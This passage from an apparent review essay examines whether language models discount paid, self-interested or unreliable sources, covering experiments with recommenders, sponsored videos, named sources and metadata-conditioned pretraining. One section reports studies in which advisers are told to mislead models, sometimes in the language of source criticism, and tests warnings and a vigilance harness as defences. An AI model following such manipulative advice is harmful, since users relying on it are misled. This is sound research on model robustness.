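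This is close to Bloch's distinction between testimony intended for readers and the evidence of witnesses in spite of themselves. Wu and colleagues give a diary entry as an example of information not meant to persuade anyone. But the prompt largely settled which source to trust, because it told Player 2 that advice did not have to be honest and that spying always revealed the opponent's real guess. A reader of Halder's diary and Manstein's memoirs has to work out which is more candid. The experiment shows only that the two models could act on such a judgment once the researchers had supplied it.

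### Sixteen recommenders

The second experiment used the scenarios from the human studies. In one, a speaker recommends a credit card and earns a referral bonus if the listener signs up. The speaker is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the bonus is $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, which makes 16 combinations. The other scenarios involve a doctor who takes payments from the maker of a drug and an estate agent who earns a commission on a house. In those, the closest of the four speakers is the listener's mother.

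Wu and colleagues asked each language model to rate, from 0 to 100, how good the offer was, how much the payment would matter to the speaker, and how much the speaker cared about the listener's well-being. They put the second and third ratings into the rational model, which predicted what the first should be, and then calculated the correlation between those predictions and the language model's own ratings of the offer. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means no relationship.

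| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
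| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Apart from DeepSeek-R1, the models that did worst were the small ones. DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results from two versions of the test. Its correlation with the rational model was 0.79 when the prompt cast it as the person receiving the recommendation, but −0.14 when a user described receiving the recommendation and asked for its opinion. The two OpenAI reasoning models also did worse in the second role, which is the one assistants usually have.

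Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less vigilant, but the comparison was not quite fair. They sampled the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 or 80 for most of the others, so chance had more effect on the reasoning models' results. They also limited responses to 750 tokens, which may have cut short some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, because it often writes much more than that before it answers. Reasoning models have changed a great deal since the study, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

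### Consistency and accuracy

A high correlation in this experiment means that a model's ratings are consistent with each other, not that they are right, because the rational model starts from the language model's own assessment of each speaker. A language model that treated a stranger with a $1,000 bonus as devoted to the user's welfare, and so as completely believable, could score as well as one that treated the stranger's motives and claims as suspect. The scenarios also gave no facts about the offer's quality, so no rating of it could be right or wrong.

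Correlation also doesn't measure how much a model discounts the recommendation. A model that lowered its rating of the card from 80 to 78 as the bonus grew would get the same score as one that lowered it from 80 to 20, if the steps were in the same proportions. Only the second model would do much to protect a user from a paid recommendation.

The comparison with people's ratings is a partial check, since a model with bizarre assumptions about strangers and mothers would probably not have matched them. But this comparison also uses correlation, so it doesn't measure size either.

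The design also made the motive very hard to miss. Each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, and only the speaker and the payment changed after the first question, so any reader would see what the experiment was about. A person who reads a single paid recommendation, or a model that encounters a single press release in training, has no such series to compare it with.

The speakers always recommended the option that might pay them, so the experiment included no statements against interest. It therefore tested the first of the four signs of source criticism, that self-serving claims count for less, but not the second.

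### Sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 300 sponsored segments from a database of ads in YouTube videos. They used GPT-4o to replace brand names with general descriptions so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of the products. They then gave three models each video's title, the channel's name and description, and the segment's transcript. As before, they asked how good the product was, how valuable the deal was to the YouTuber, and how much the YouTuber cared about the viewer.

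The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, especially the channel's intentions and incentives. The table gives the range of correlations with the rational model across four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions incentives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
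| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models' ratings of the products were almost uncorrelated with their ratings of the speakers. The extra sentence raised the correlation in all 12 comparisons, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. Two alternative sentences, one about the speaker's goals and one about possible bias, raised GPT-4o's correlation less overall. Even the highest correlation was far below GPT-4o's average of 0.91 in the scenarios.

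Wu and colleagues suggest that long, noisy transcripts distract models from the speaker's motives. As evidence, they report higher correlations for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. With one version of the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter and almost exactly 0 for the longest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because six of the 24 correlations in the comparison are zero to 14 decimal places. The fitted rational model probably predicted the same rating for every product in those six groups, and if so, those correlations don't measure vigilance.

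Low correlations could also be expected from a vigilant model. The scenarios changed the speaker and kept the card the same, but everything differed between videos, and a sensible reader would rate a mattress and a mobile game differently whoever was advertising them. All 300 speakers had been paid, and the transcripts rarely reveal how much, so a model had little variation in motive to track. The test would not detect a large discount applied equally to every product, such as 30 points off because the segment was an advertisement. The researchers collected no human ratings of the videos, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

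The effect of the extra sentence is uncertain for a similar reason. The researchers added it to the questions about both the products and the speakers. If it primed a model with the idea of sponsorship each time, all the ratings might move together without becoming more accurate.

A more direct test would show a model the same transcript twice, once as a paid segment and once as the opinion of someone who had bought the product. The difference between the two ratings would measure how much the model discounts a paid speaker's claims. Researchers could then make the motive gradually less obvious, first stating the fee, then mentioning only that a sponsor exists, then leaving only a promotional code. The scenarios and the videos are at opposite ends of this scale, but they differ in too many other ways to show at what point a model stops discounting the claims.

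### Advisers who hide their motives

The scenarios stated the speaker's motive, but in the experiments by Robinson and colleagues, the adviser concealed it. The six models from 2026 often followed bad advice even though they gave the suggested action a low value when asked. Some of the misleading advice used the language of source criticism. In the web navigation task, which involved finding a safe download, an adviser instructed to mislead dismissed the correct link as "generic hype with no publisher context" and described a worse one as a vetted catalogue entry.

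The first version of the paper, from February 2026, tested five models from 2025 on box-pushing puzzles. It mainly found that a model can be good at a task and still be swayed by bad advice about it. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast solved nearly every puzzle without help. With a malicious adviser, GPT-5 scored 0.76 for vigilance, on a scale from −1 to 1, and Grok 4 Fast scored −0.52, the lowest of the five. When the prompt warned that the adviser might be malicious, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall vigilance score rose from 0.03 to 0.63, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

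The later version compares a warning of this kind with what Robinson and colleagues call a vigilance harness. The harness is a procedure around the model that uses the model's own estimates of how good an action is and a threshold the researchers set to match how well the model performs on its own. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models and three tasks. Without an adviser, the average was 71%.

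| Precaution | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness recovered most of the performance lost to misleading advice, about twice as much as the warning did. Both precautions also removed much of the benefit of helpful advice. With the harness, the models did about as well as if they had ignored the adviser. In web navigation, they did slightly better with a misleading adviser than with a helpful one. A historian who applied such a rule to Manstein would not be misled by his excuses, but would also lose his account of where each corps was.

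The effect of the warning varied greatly among models. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate under misleading advice by 35 points but left Grok 4.5's practically unchanged. It also made almost no difference when models chose between pieces of code, where the flaws were subtle.

The harness checks the content of advice and would do so whatever the adviser's motive, so it is useful when a model can judge a suggestion for itself. In the box-pushing puzzles, the newer models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning worked better than the harness. The harness would not help with the shooting on the bridge, where a model has to consider who is making a claim and why.

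### A doubtful result about teachers

In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar formula to teaching, replacing benevolence with the teacher's stance, which ranges from caring only about immediate results to caring about long-term understanding. A prompt leads the model to reason about the teacher's stance and incentives before deciding how far to trust the lesson. They report correlations with their rational model of 0.94 in structured scenarios and 0.29 to 0.35 on real teaching material, and present both as improvements on existing models.

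The comparison is not reliable. Chen and colleagues say that they tested ten existing models with scenarios about language tutors, but all 30 correlations they report for those models are identical to those Wu and colleagues had published for credit cards, drugs and houses. Their 16 figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real teaching material are also identical to Wu and colleagues' figures for YouTube advertisements. New experiments on a different task would not reproduce 46 results to three decimal places. Chen and colleagues also don't identify in their tables which model they used the new prompt with. The paper is therefore not evidence that prompting a model with an explicit theory of the speaker's motives helps, although it may well do so.

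### Motives that nobody states

Few training documents mention the author's payment alongside the claim, as the credit card scenario did. When the motive is unknown, the rational model averages over the possible motives. Suppose the recommendation of card A is anonymous, and is as likely to come from the unpaid friend as from the paid stranger. Belief in A then rises to 67%, which is too low if the friend wrote it and too high if the stranger did. If nine in ten such recommendations come from paid strangers, belief rises only to 55%. A reader who knows how much of a kind of writing is promotional can therefore apply a sensible average discount without identifying the authors.

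A language model might have learned such averages, since its training data includes much promotional writing and many complaints about it. None of these experiments tested for this. The one with sponsored videos came closest, but its correlations could not detect a discount that applied equally to all the videos.

Recommendations are also a simple kind of testimony. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues point out that people with an agenda often mislead by selecting true statements. For example, a researcher funded by a drug company might report that some patients improved and leave out that most did not. To discount such a report, a reader has to ask what a candid researcher would have added. A model could do well with the 16 recommenders and still miss this kind of omission, because every recommender made the same simple and complete claim.

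The scenario results make it less likely that models answer uncritically because they never learned the principle that a motive can make a speaker less trustworthy. By 2024, large models had already learned that payment makes advice less trustworthy and that payment matters less when the speaker cares about the listener, presumably from ordinary text and any later training. If such a model repeats a ministry's account as fact, the cause is probably something else. It may have failed to apply the principle without a reminder, as seems to have happened with the advertisements, or it may no longer have had the information needed to apply it.

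A reminder could fix only the first of these problems. If a user asking about the shooting on the bridge added a sentence about intentions and incentives, a model that still connected the official version with the ministry could discount that version. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can absorb a claim without keeping track of where it came from. In that case the reminder could only make the model more cautious in general, reducing its confidence in the witnesses' account as much as in the ministry's.

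## Tests that give the model named sources in conflict

Web search results usually show who published each page, but seldom what the publisher stood to gain. When pages conflict, the model has to rely on what it learned about publishers in training. Researchers have studied this by attributing conflicting claims to governments, newspapers, web forums and private individuals. Models have strong and fairly consistent preferences among such sources. But most of the tests use claims in which no source has a stake, so they measure trust in authority and not whether models account for a source's self-interest.

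### Governments above social media

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of small tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. One table might give a hall's capacity as 250 and the other as 280. A label attributed each table to an invented government body, newspaper, individual or social media user, and the model had to pick a value. The models could not know the right answer or the particular source's reputation, so they could only go by the type of source. Without labels, they chose the two values about equally often.

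Eleven of the 13 models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The preferences persisted when the models could answer that the tables did not settle the question. This ranking is a sensible default for a reader who knows nothing else, since a public register is probably more reliable about a hall's capacity than a stranger online.

Repetition easily reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a social media version of the facts and gave the social media version extra support in three ways.

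| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6.2 |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |

(The units are points on the study's own scale. For comparison, the smallest Gemma 3 model's usual preference for a government table over an unlabelled one was 29.6.)

Naming a second user made little difference, but showing the same table again made the models favour it, even though both copies were labelled as coming from one user. A historian would count the two copies once, and might suspect copying even if two users had posted identical tables.

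People similarly rate a statement as more accurate when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the models, the effect was strongest when neither version had a label, so naming the source weakened it a little. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition also weakened the effect, but usually did not restore the original ranking. An assistant that finds ten reprints of a press release could therefore give them far too much weight, even if every page credits the same company.

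### Training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by further training. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma 3 4B as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's answers to prompts without repetition. The student saw each conflict both with and without a repeated table, and training reduced this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × (difference between teacher and student, no table repeated) + 0.8 × (difference between the teacher with no table repeated and the student with one repeated)

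The first term keeps the student's preferences unchanged. The second penalises the student whenever a repeated table changes its answer. Training used 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals. The test used other invented facts and two kinds of source absent from training, governments and social media users.

When a government table conflicted with an unlabelled one, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55. The student model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. When a government conflicted with a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by a similar proportion, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

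This is good evidence that a model can learn to count repeated copies as one source, at least when the copies are identical tables in a prompt. As the researchers acknowledge, a program that deletes duplicates would also work in such a simple setting. Reworded press releases are harder to handle because the model must recognise that they share an origin. The method also treats the teacher's ranking as correct, so if the teacher trusts governments too much, the student will learn to do the same.

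### Fan fiction and encyclopedias

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy, uses sources that differ much more in quality. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Reddit and a fan fiction site. In one example, the encyclopedia gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion. The researchers gave each document a web address and prompted the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

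In the first of three tasks, only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the model was supposed to say it did not know. In the second, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using anything from the unreliable document. The table gives the failure rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was the *New York Times*.

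| Model | Answers from the story alone | Fails to give the newspaper's figure | Uses the story in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 28.3% | 45.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 7.2% | 41.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 8.0% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 9.3% | 10.0% |

All the models could identify the more reliable sources when asked. The second column shows that the reasoning models mostly chose a more reliable source's figure when it conflicted with the story's. When no better source gave a different figure, they nearly always repeated the story's. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration, but it then included a grant programme that only the story mentioned. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

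Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the second task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed on 29% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24%, compared with averages of 20% and 9% on the invented documents. The researchers suggest that real articles are harder to tell apart because they are written in similar styles. If so, some of the models' success on the invented documents came from recognising the style of a story or a forum post, which would be little help against a well-written communiqué.

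The scoring also conflicts with source criticism, because the second task counted an answer that gave both figures as wrong. A historian with two conflicting documents would often report both and say where each came from. A novelist who invents a budget is also not an interested witness, because the novelist does not ask anyone to believe it. The test shows whether models can set aside fiction and rumour, which is easier than discounting a sincere-looking account from someone with a motive.

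### The name above the article

A real newspaper has its own reputation as well as being a type of source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these reputations affect which articles 12 models choose. For each of 3,855 events, the model chose one of three articles from AllSides, a site that collects coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

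Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the models' choices. When the researchers swapped the names so that right-leaning articles appeared under left-leaning or centrist outlets, models chose right-leaning articles more often. Most of the larger models therefore had a preference for certain outlets that was partly independent of what the articles said. Telling them not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

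Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, looked for where inside a model such a preference takes effect. They showed vision-language models, which read images as well as text, pictures of news pages that differed only in the masthead, and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source", yes or no. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the odds of a yes correspond to a probability of 99.8% under the *New York Times* masthead and 1% under the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The model's ranking of the eight outlets largely matched ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets (a correlation of 0.88, though eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate).

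The researchers then varied the evidence in the articles. One version named its sources and cited public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table shows the average odds as probabilities of a yes answer.

| Masthead | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Four highly rated outlets | 99% | 83% |
| Four poorly rated outlets | 27% | 1.5% |

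By the researchers' measure, the outlet's name mattered about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the article. The model could tell the articles apart, since it answered correctly when asked whether they cited specific sources. But the main question was about the news *source*, and a reader who knows the *National Enquirer* could reasonably answer no however good one article was. The ratio also depends on how much the chosen outlets and articles differed, and would be smaller if the outlets were Reuters and the BBC.

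The researchers copied the model's internal state from its processing of one page into its processing of another, one layer at a time, to find where the masthead takes effect. The model has 28 layers, which are its successive stages of computation. Copying had almost no effect on the answer before layer 19, and most of the effect appeared from about layer 21. The masthead and the evidence influenced the answer at the same stage, but the masthead had the larger influence. A second family of models showed the same pattern at a similar relative depth.

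By adjusting the model's internal state in a single direction, Liao and Cao could also shift its assessment of every outlet, including outlets they had not used to find that direction. This suggests that the model places outlets on one general scale of credibility. If the model had only this scale, it would be as coarse a guide as a persona, because it ignores the subject of a claim. The outlets had no stake in the articles' subjects, such as reservoirs and telescopes, so the experiment could not show whether the model makes finer distinctions.

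Naming a reporter or mentioning an authority in the text had very little effect on this model's answer. This is another reason for concern, because in much reporting the interested party is the official being quoted. When a respected newspaper quotes a ministry, the newspaper's reputation is good evidence that the ministry made the claim but much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

### Impossible statistics

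A source can also seem authoritative because of how it writes. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this in more than a million trials with six models. Each trial was an invented office conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one, a senior partner, a bank and a customer all put the share of customers that a company keeps at 80% to 85%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The researchers measured how far the model sided with the analyst:

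reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The others average about 82%, so an estimate of 82% scores 0 for reliance and an estimate of 49% scores 1. Reliance was low when the analyst only stated the figure, but describing a plausible method with statistics raised it by 0.445 on average.

In some trials, those statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst claimed that data on 2,400 customers put the answer between 48.97% and 49.03%, but a sample of that size should give a range about four points wide. All six models nearly always identified this error when they reviewed the claim by itself. In one trial of the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious but still gave the analyst's work significant weight, settling on 52% to 55%. The spin experiment by Yun and colleagues also found that models could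 notice a problem without acting on it.

The researchers tried several instructions. In the most detailed, they gave the model a checklist of the kinds of statistical error to look for and told it to give less weight to sources that made them. The table shows how much the model relied on the analyst when nobody else agreed with the analyst.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
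|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

In Pradhan and Goley's tests, the checklist widened the gap between responses to valid and impossible statistics in every model, from 0.04 to 0.18 on average. GPT-5.4 relied much less on the impossible statistics while barely changing its response to the valid ones. These results are more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that prompting produces only "blanket skepticism", although a user would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

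The ordinary results also include errors that the models could not have caught. In a marketing example, the flaw was a significance level that the experiment's design could not produce, and no model identified it in more than 23% of reviews. In the customer example, where the flaw was easy to see, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst almost the same share of influence whether the analyst cited impossible statistics or none. They apparently ignored the impossible range, whereas a historian would also ask what else the analyst had made up.

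### Authority and disinterest

A government is an authoritative source on its own laws, but it has a stake in how its wars are described. In the invented shooting on the bridge, the interior ministry may know better than anyone how long the bridge is and who fired first, but it has a reason to lie only about who fired first. A model that used a fixed ranking with governments at the top would accept the ministry's word on both.

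Schuster and colleagues recognise that their ranking has exceptions. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and they note that lobbyists can capture institutions. But a government has little reason to lie about the subjects of their test questions, such as the capacity of an invented hall.

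Khan and colleagues did vary the topic, and the models' preferences changed with it. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. So models do not apply one ranking to everything. But these cases varied the source's expertise, and the source with the most expertise can also be the least disinterested. An army knows more than anyone else about its own operations and also has the most to hide about them. A model that had learned only to look for the relevant expert would trust the army most on this subject, where a historian would be especially careful.

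Pradhan and Goley's experiment comes closest to testing how models respond to a source's conflict of interest. Half the time, a source's message included a remark that the researchers describe as disclosing such a conflict. These remarks changed reliance on the analyst by 0.018 on average, about a twenty-fifth of the effect of describing a method. Presenting one of the other sources as senior had no effect.

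This is weak evidence that models ignore a source's self-interest, because many of the remarks were indirect or concerned something else. In one, an advertising agency had proposed doubling its fee on the strength of the results, which is a clear motive to exaggerate. In another, a forecasting model had predicted the previous outbreak two weeks early, which is a reason to trust it. Averaging over such different remarks could hide a real tendency to give self-interested claims less weight. A new analysis restricted to the agency's claims would be more informative, especially if it separated high estimates, which served the agency's interest, from low ones.

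None of these studies changes the topic so that the same source has a stake in one claim and none in another, and no other study that does so has come to light. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) offers part of the design. It gave models texts to evaluate and varied whether they were told that a language model or a person of a particular nationality had written them. Researchers could choose topics in which some of those nationalities have a stake and others do not, then measure

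discount for interest = preference for the source on a neutral topic − preference for the same source on a topic in which it has a stake

If a model sided with the ministry in 80% of conflicts about the bridge's length but 40% of conflicts about the shooting, the discount would be 40 points. If both figures were 80%, it would be zero. A model might become more cautious about any claim that involves violence, so the experiment would need a comparison source with equal access to the facts and nothing to gain. It should also include cases in which the ministry admits that its soldiers fired first.

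### What models learned about sources in training

The prompts in these experiments did not describe the sources' reputations, so the models must have learned them in training. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets in a similar order, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same web text. Larger models usually had stronger preferences. Later training also matters, since a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's reasoning ranked sources quite differently from Meta's version.

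How often an outlet appears in the corpus does not explain its rank. Khan and colleagues searched ten pretraining corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had fewer and ranked high. A document was counted whether it praised an outlet's standards or complained about them, but a model that has learned to predict both kinds of text can probably tell them apart. If the rankings come from what people have written about each outlet, the model may only be repeating critics, as it may be with Manstein's memoirs.

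Some of this knowledge is tied to particular names. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it appeared under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle. Some models also rated an outlet's age more or less favorably depending on whether the prompt gave the founding year or the number of years since. A model could therefore fail to apply much of a source's reputation, good or bad, to a copied article that carries only an abbreviated credit.

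Models also seem to have learned to associate technical writing with reliability. Pradhan and Goley suggest that technical language is a useful sign of quality in published text. They also suggest that training gives a model little practice at catching impossible statistics, because published statistics are nearly always consistent. When they tested OLMo 3 at four stages of its later training, its ability to tell a suitable method from irrelevant jargon improved overall, but the difference between its reliance on valid statistics and on impossible ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

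A model can use a source's reputation to judge a document in the prompt, but that reputation may not have affected what the model learned from the source during training. Style apparently does affect what models learn. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues studied models trained on texts that contradicted each other. The models learned faster from formal texts and those with fewer spelling mistakes, and tended to favour their version of the facts. Larger models showed a stronger preference. Formal, carefully checked prose is often a sign of expertise, but a ministry's press office produces it too, and a witness who posts from a phone after a shooting usually does not.

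## Training methods that could teach a model where its text came from

Developers usually have the web address of every page they train on, but in ordinary pretraining the model gets only the text. It learns from a ministry's announcement and a witness's post without the information that would most clearly distinguish them. Some training methods give the model that information, while others use it earlier to decide which pages go into the corpus. Researchers designed most of these methods to make training more efficient or answers easier to check, so any benefit for source criticism would be a by-product.

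### An address before every page

Metadata conditioning means placing information about a document next to its text during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. Only the document's own words count towards the training error, so the model can use the address to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the address itself.

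The last 10% of training leaves the addresses out. A model trained without this final stage came to depend on them. It averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests that contain no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

With the final stage, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well. MeCo also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it worked on three corpora. The researchers had the resources for only one run per experiment.

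The tests mostly cover school subjects and common sense, which few sources have reason to lie about. One of the ten, TruthfulQA, tests common misconceptions. MeCo raised the score on it from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on more text (240 billion tokens) produced most of that gain, raising the score to 37.8%.

A user can also steer a MeCo model by putting a web address, real or invented, in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model much less likely to produce abusive text.

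The model has evidently learned what kind of writing goes with an address. In the invented shooting on the bridge, a user could probably get the ministry's version by adding the ministry's address and the witnesses' version by adding one of theirs, but someone still has to decide which address to add.

### Labels without reputations

Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a meaningless string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the model did exactly as well on average as with real addresses. The labels apparently help as long as they show which pages come from the same site, even if they don't show whether that site is an encyclopedia or a tabloid. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked almost as well, although they don't identify a source.

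The researchers suggest that the model may learn which groups of pages are useful and prioritise them, or that it may just organise what it learns better, without learning anything about their quality. The result with meaningless strings doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were also random, and the model still learned to trust one more than the other from the claims that appeared under each.

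However, if a source is labeled with a meaningless string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", a model can learn only the source's track record. When a journalist writes that a ministry lies about its soldiers, the model cannot connect the ministry's name with that string. To learn about a source's motives from what others write about it, the model needs a label that other texts also use.

Even a real address doesn't directly teach the model to discount the text that follows. Like the letterhead in the bridge example, it only makes the ministry's version easier to predict in the ministry's documents. The final stage of MeCo then trains the model on the unlabelled mixture, where the ministry's version still has its 80% share.

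MeCo could help indirectly. Putting the address before the text might make a self-serving claim easier to predict, so that training on it changes the weights less, as in the example of the convicted field marshal. Gao and colleagues did not look for this effect, and they acknowledge they don't know how the method works.

### Which labels help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Only full web addresses made training more efficient. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that other labels could also help if they were detailed enough. The table shows how much text a model trained with labels needed to match one trained without them on 100 billion tokens.

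| Label before each document | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Full web address | 60 billion |
| Quality score, in three levels | No saving |
| Quality score, in much finer steps | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, in 576 combinations | No saving |
| Topic and format, in unlimited categories | 80 billion |

Using the address and the detailed quality score together brought no further gain. The first of these studies also failed to reproduce MeCo's benefit, perhaps because it used different data and tests. Labels helped when the researchers mixed in 10% unlabelled text throughout training instead of saving it for the end.

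None of these labels records what an author stood to gain. The quality score estimates how educational a page is, so a government's account of its own history, written for schools, could score very well. Full URLs may help partly because the last part of a URL often summarises the page, which makes some of the page's words easier to predict.

The method is already in commercial use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes placing the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. StepFun initially trained the model to predict these labels as well, which MeCo does not do. If other developers do the same without publishing it, some current models may connect claims with their publishers better than the older models tested in most audits.

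### Why labels can hurt

Training with labels can also make a model worse at recognising the source of unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar combined five choices, each between two sets of rules, which gives 32 possible grammars. Labels revealed none, some or all of the five choices. In the labelled corpora, half the strings had their labels hidden.

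The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without labels, and checked whether it could finish the string grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely on the shortest of these prompts. After five symbols, simple classifiers could hardly identify the grammar from these models' internal states, but they could from those of the model trained without labels. A model that can often read the grammar from a label seems to learn less about how to infer it from a few symbols. On longer prompts, the models trained with labels caught up with the one trained without them, and some did slightly better.

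Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary English. Training with web addresses improved answers when the prompt included five worked examples, but made no clear difference when the prompt had no examples.

This could be a serious problem for source criticism. When official text appears on an unrelated website, such as the biotech company's, only the wording identifies it, and labels might make a model worse at recognising it, especially in short excerpts. The effect may be much weaker in real text, though, because a sentence of party slogans reveals far more about its author than five symbols reveal about a grammar.

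### Questions whose answer depends on place

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether source labels help a model choose between the different accounts it has learned. They trained models from scratch on English-language news, some with each article's web address, country and continent before the text and some without. They then asked 1,700 questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. They asked each question twice, with labels for two different countries, and counted how often the model preferred the right answer both times.

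At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with labels succeeded on 7.8% of the questions and the one trained without them on 6.0%. At 3 billion, the figures were 24.1% and 21.4%. Training with labels helped a little, but the larger size helped far more. The paper also reports accuracy gains of 6.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Those are larger because they compare a model that had labels both in training and in the prompt with one that had neither, and so had no information about which country the question concerned.

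Changing the answer with the country is correct for census agencies, because each country has its own, but it would be a mistake for the shooting on the bridge, where only one side fired first. A model that credited Popov with the radio under a Russian label and Marconi under an Italian one would score very well on a test like this. Commercial models already do much the same when they praise the Chinese government in Chinese and criticise it in English. Geographic labels give the user more control over perspective inheritance, but they don't make the model less biased toward its sources.

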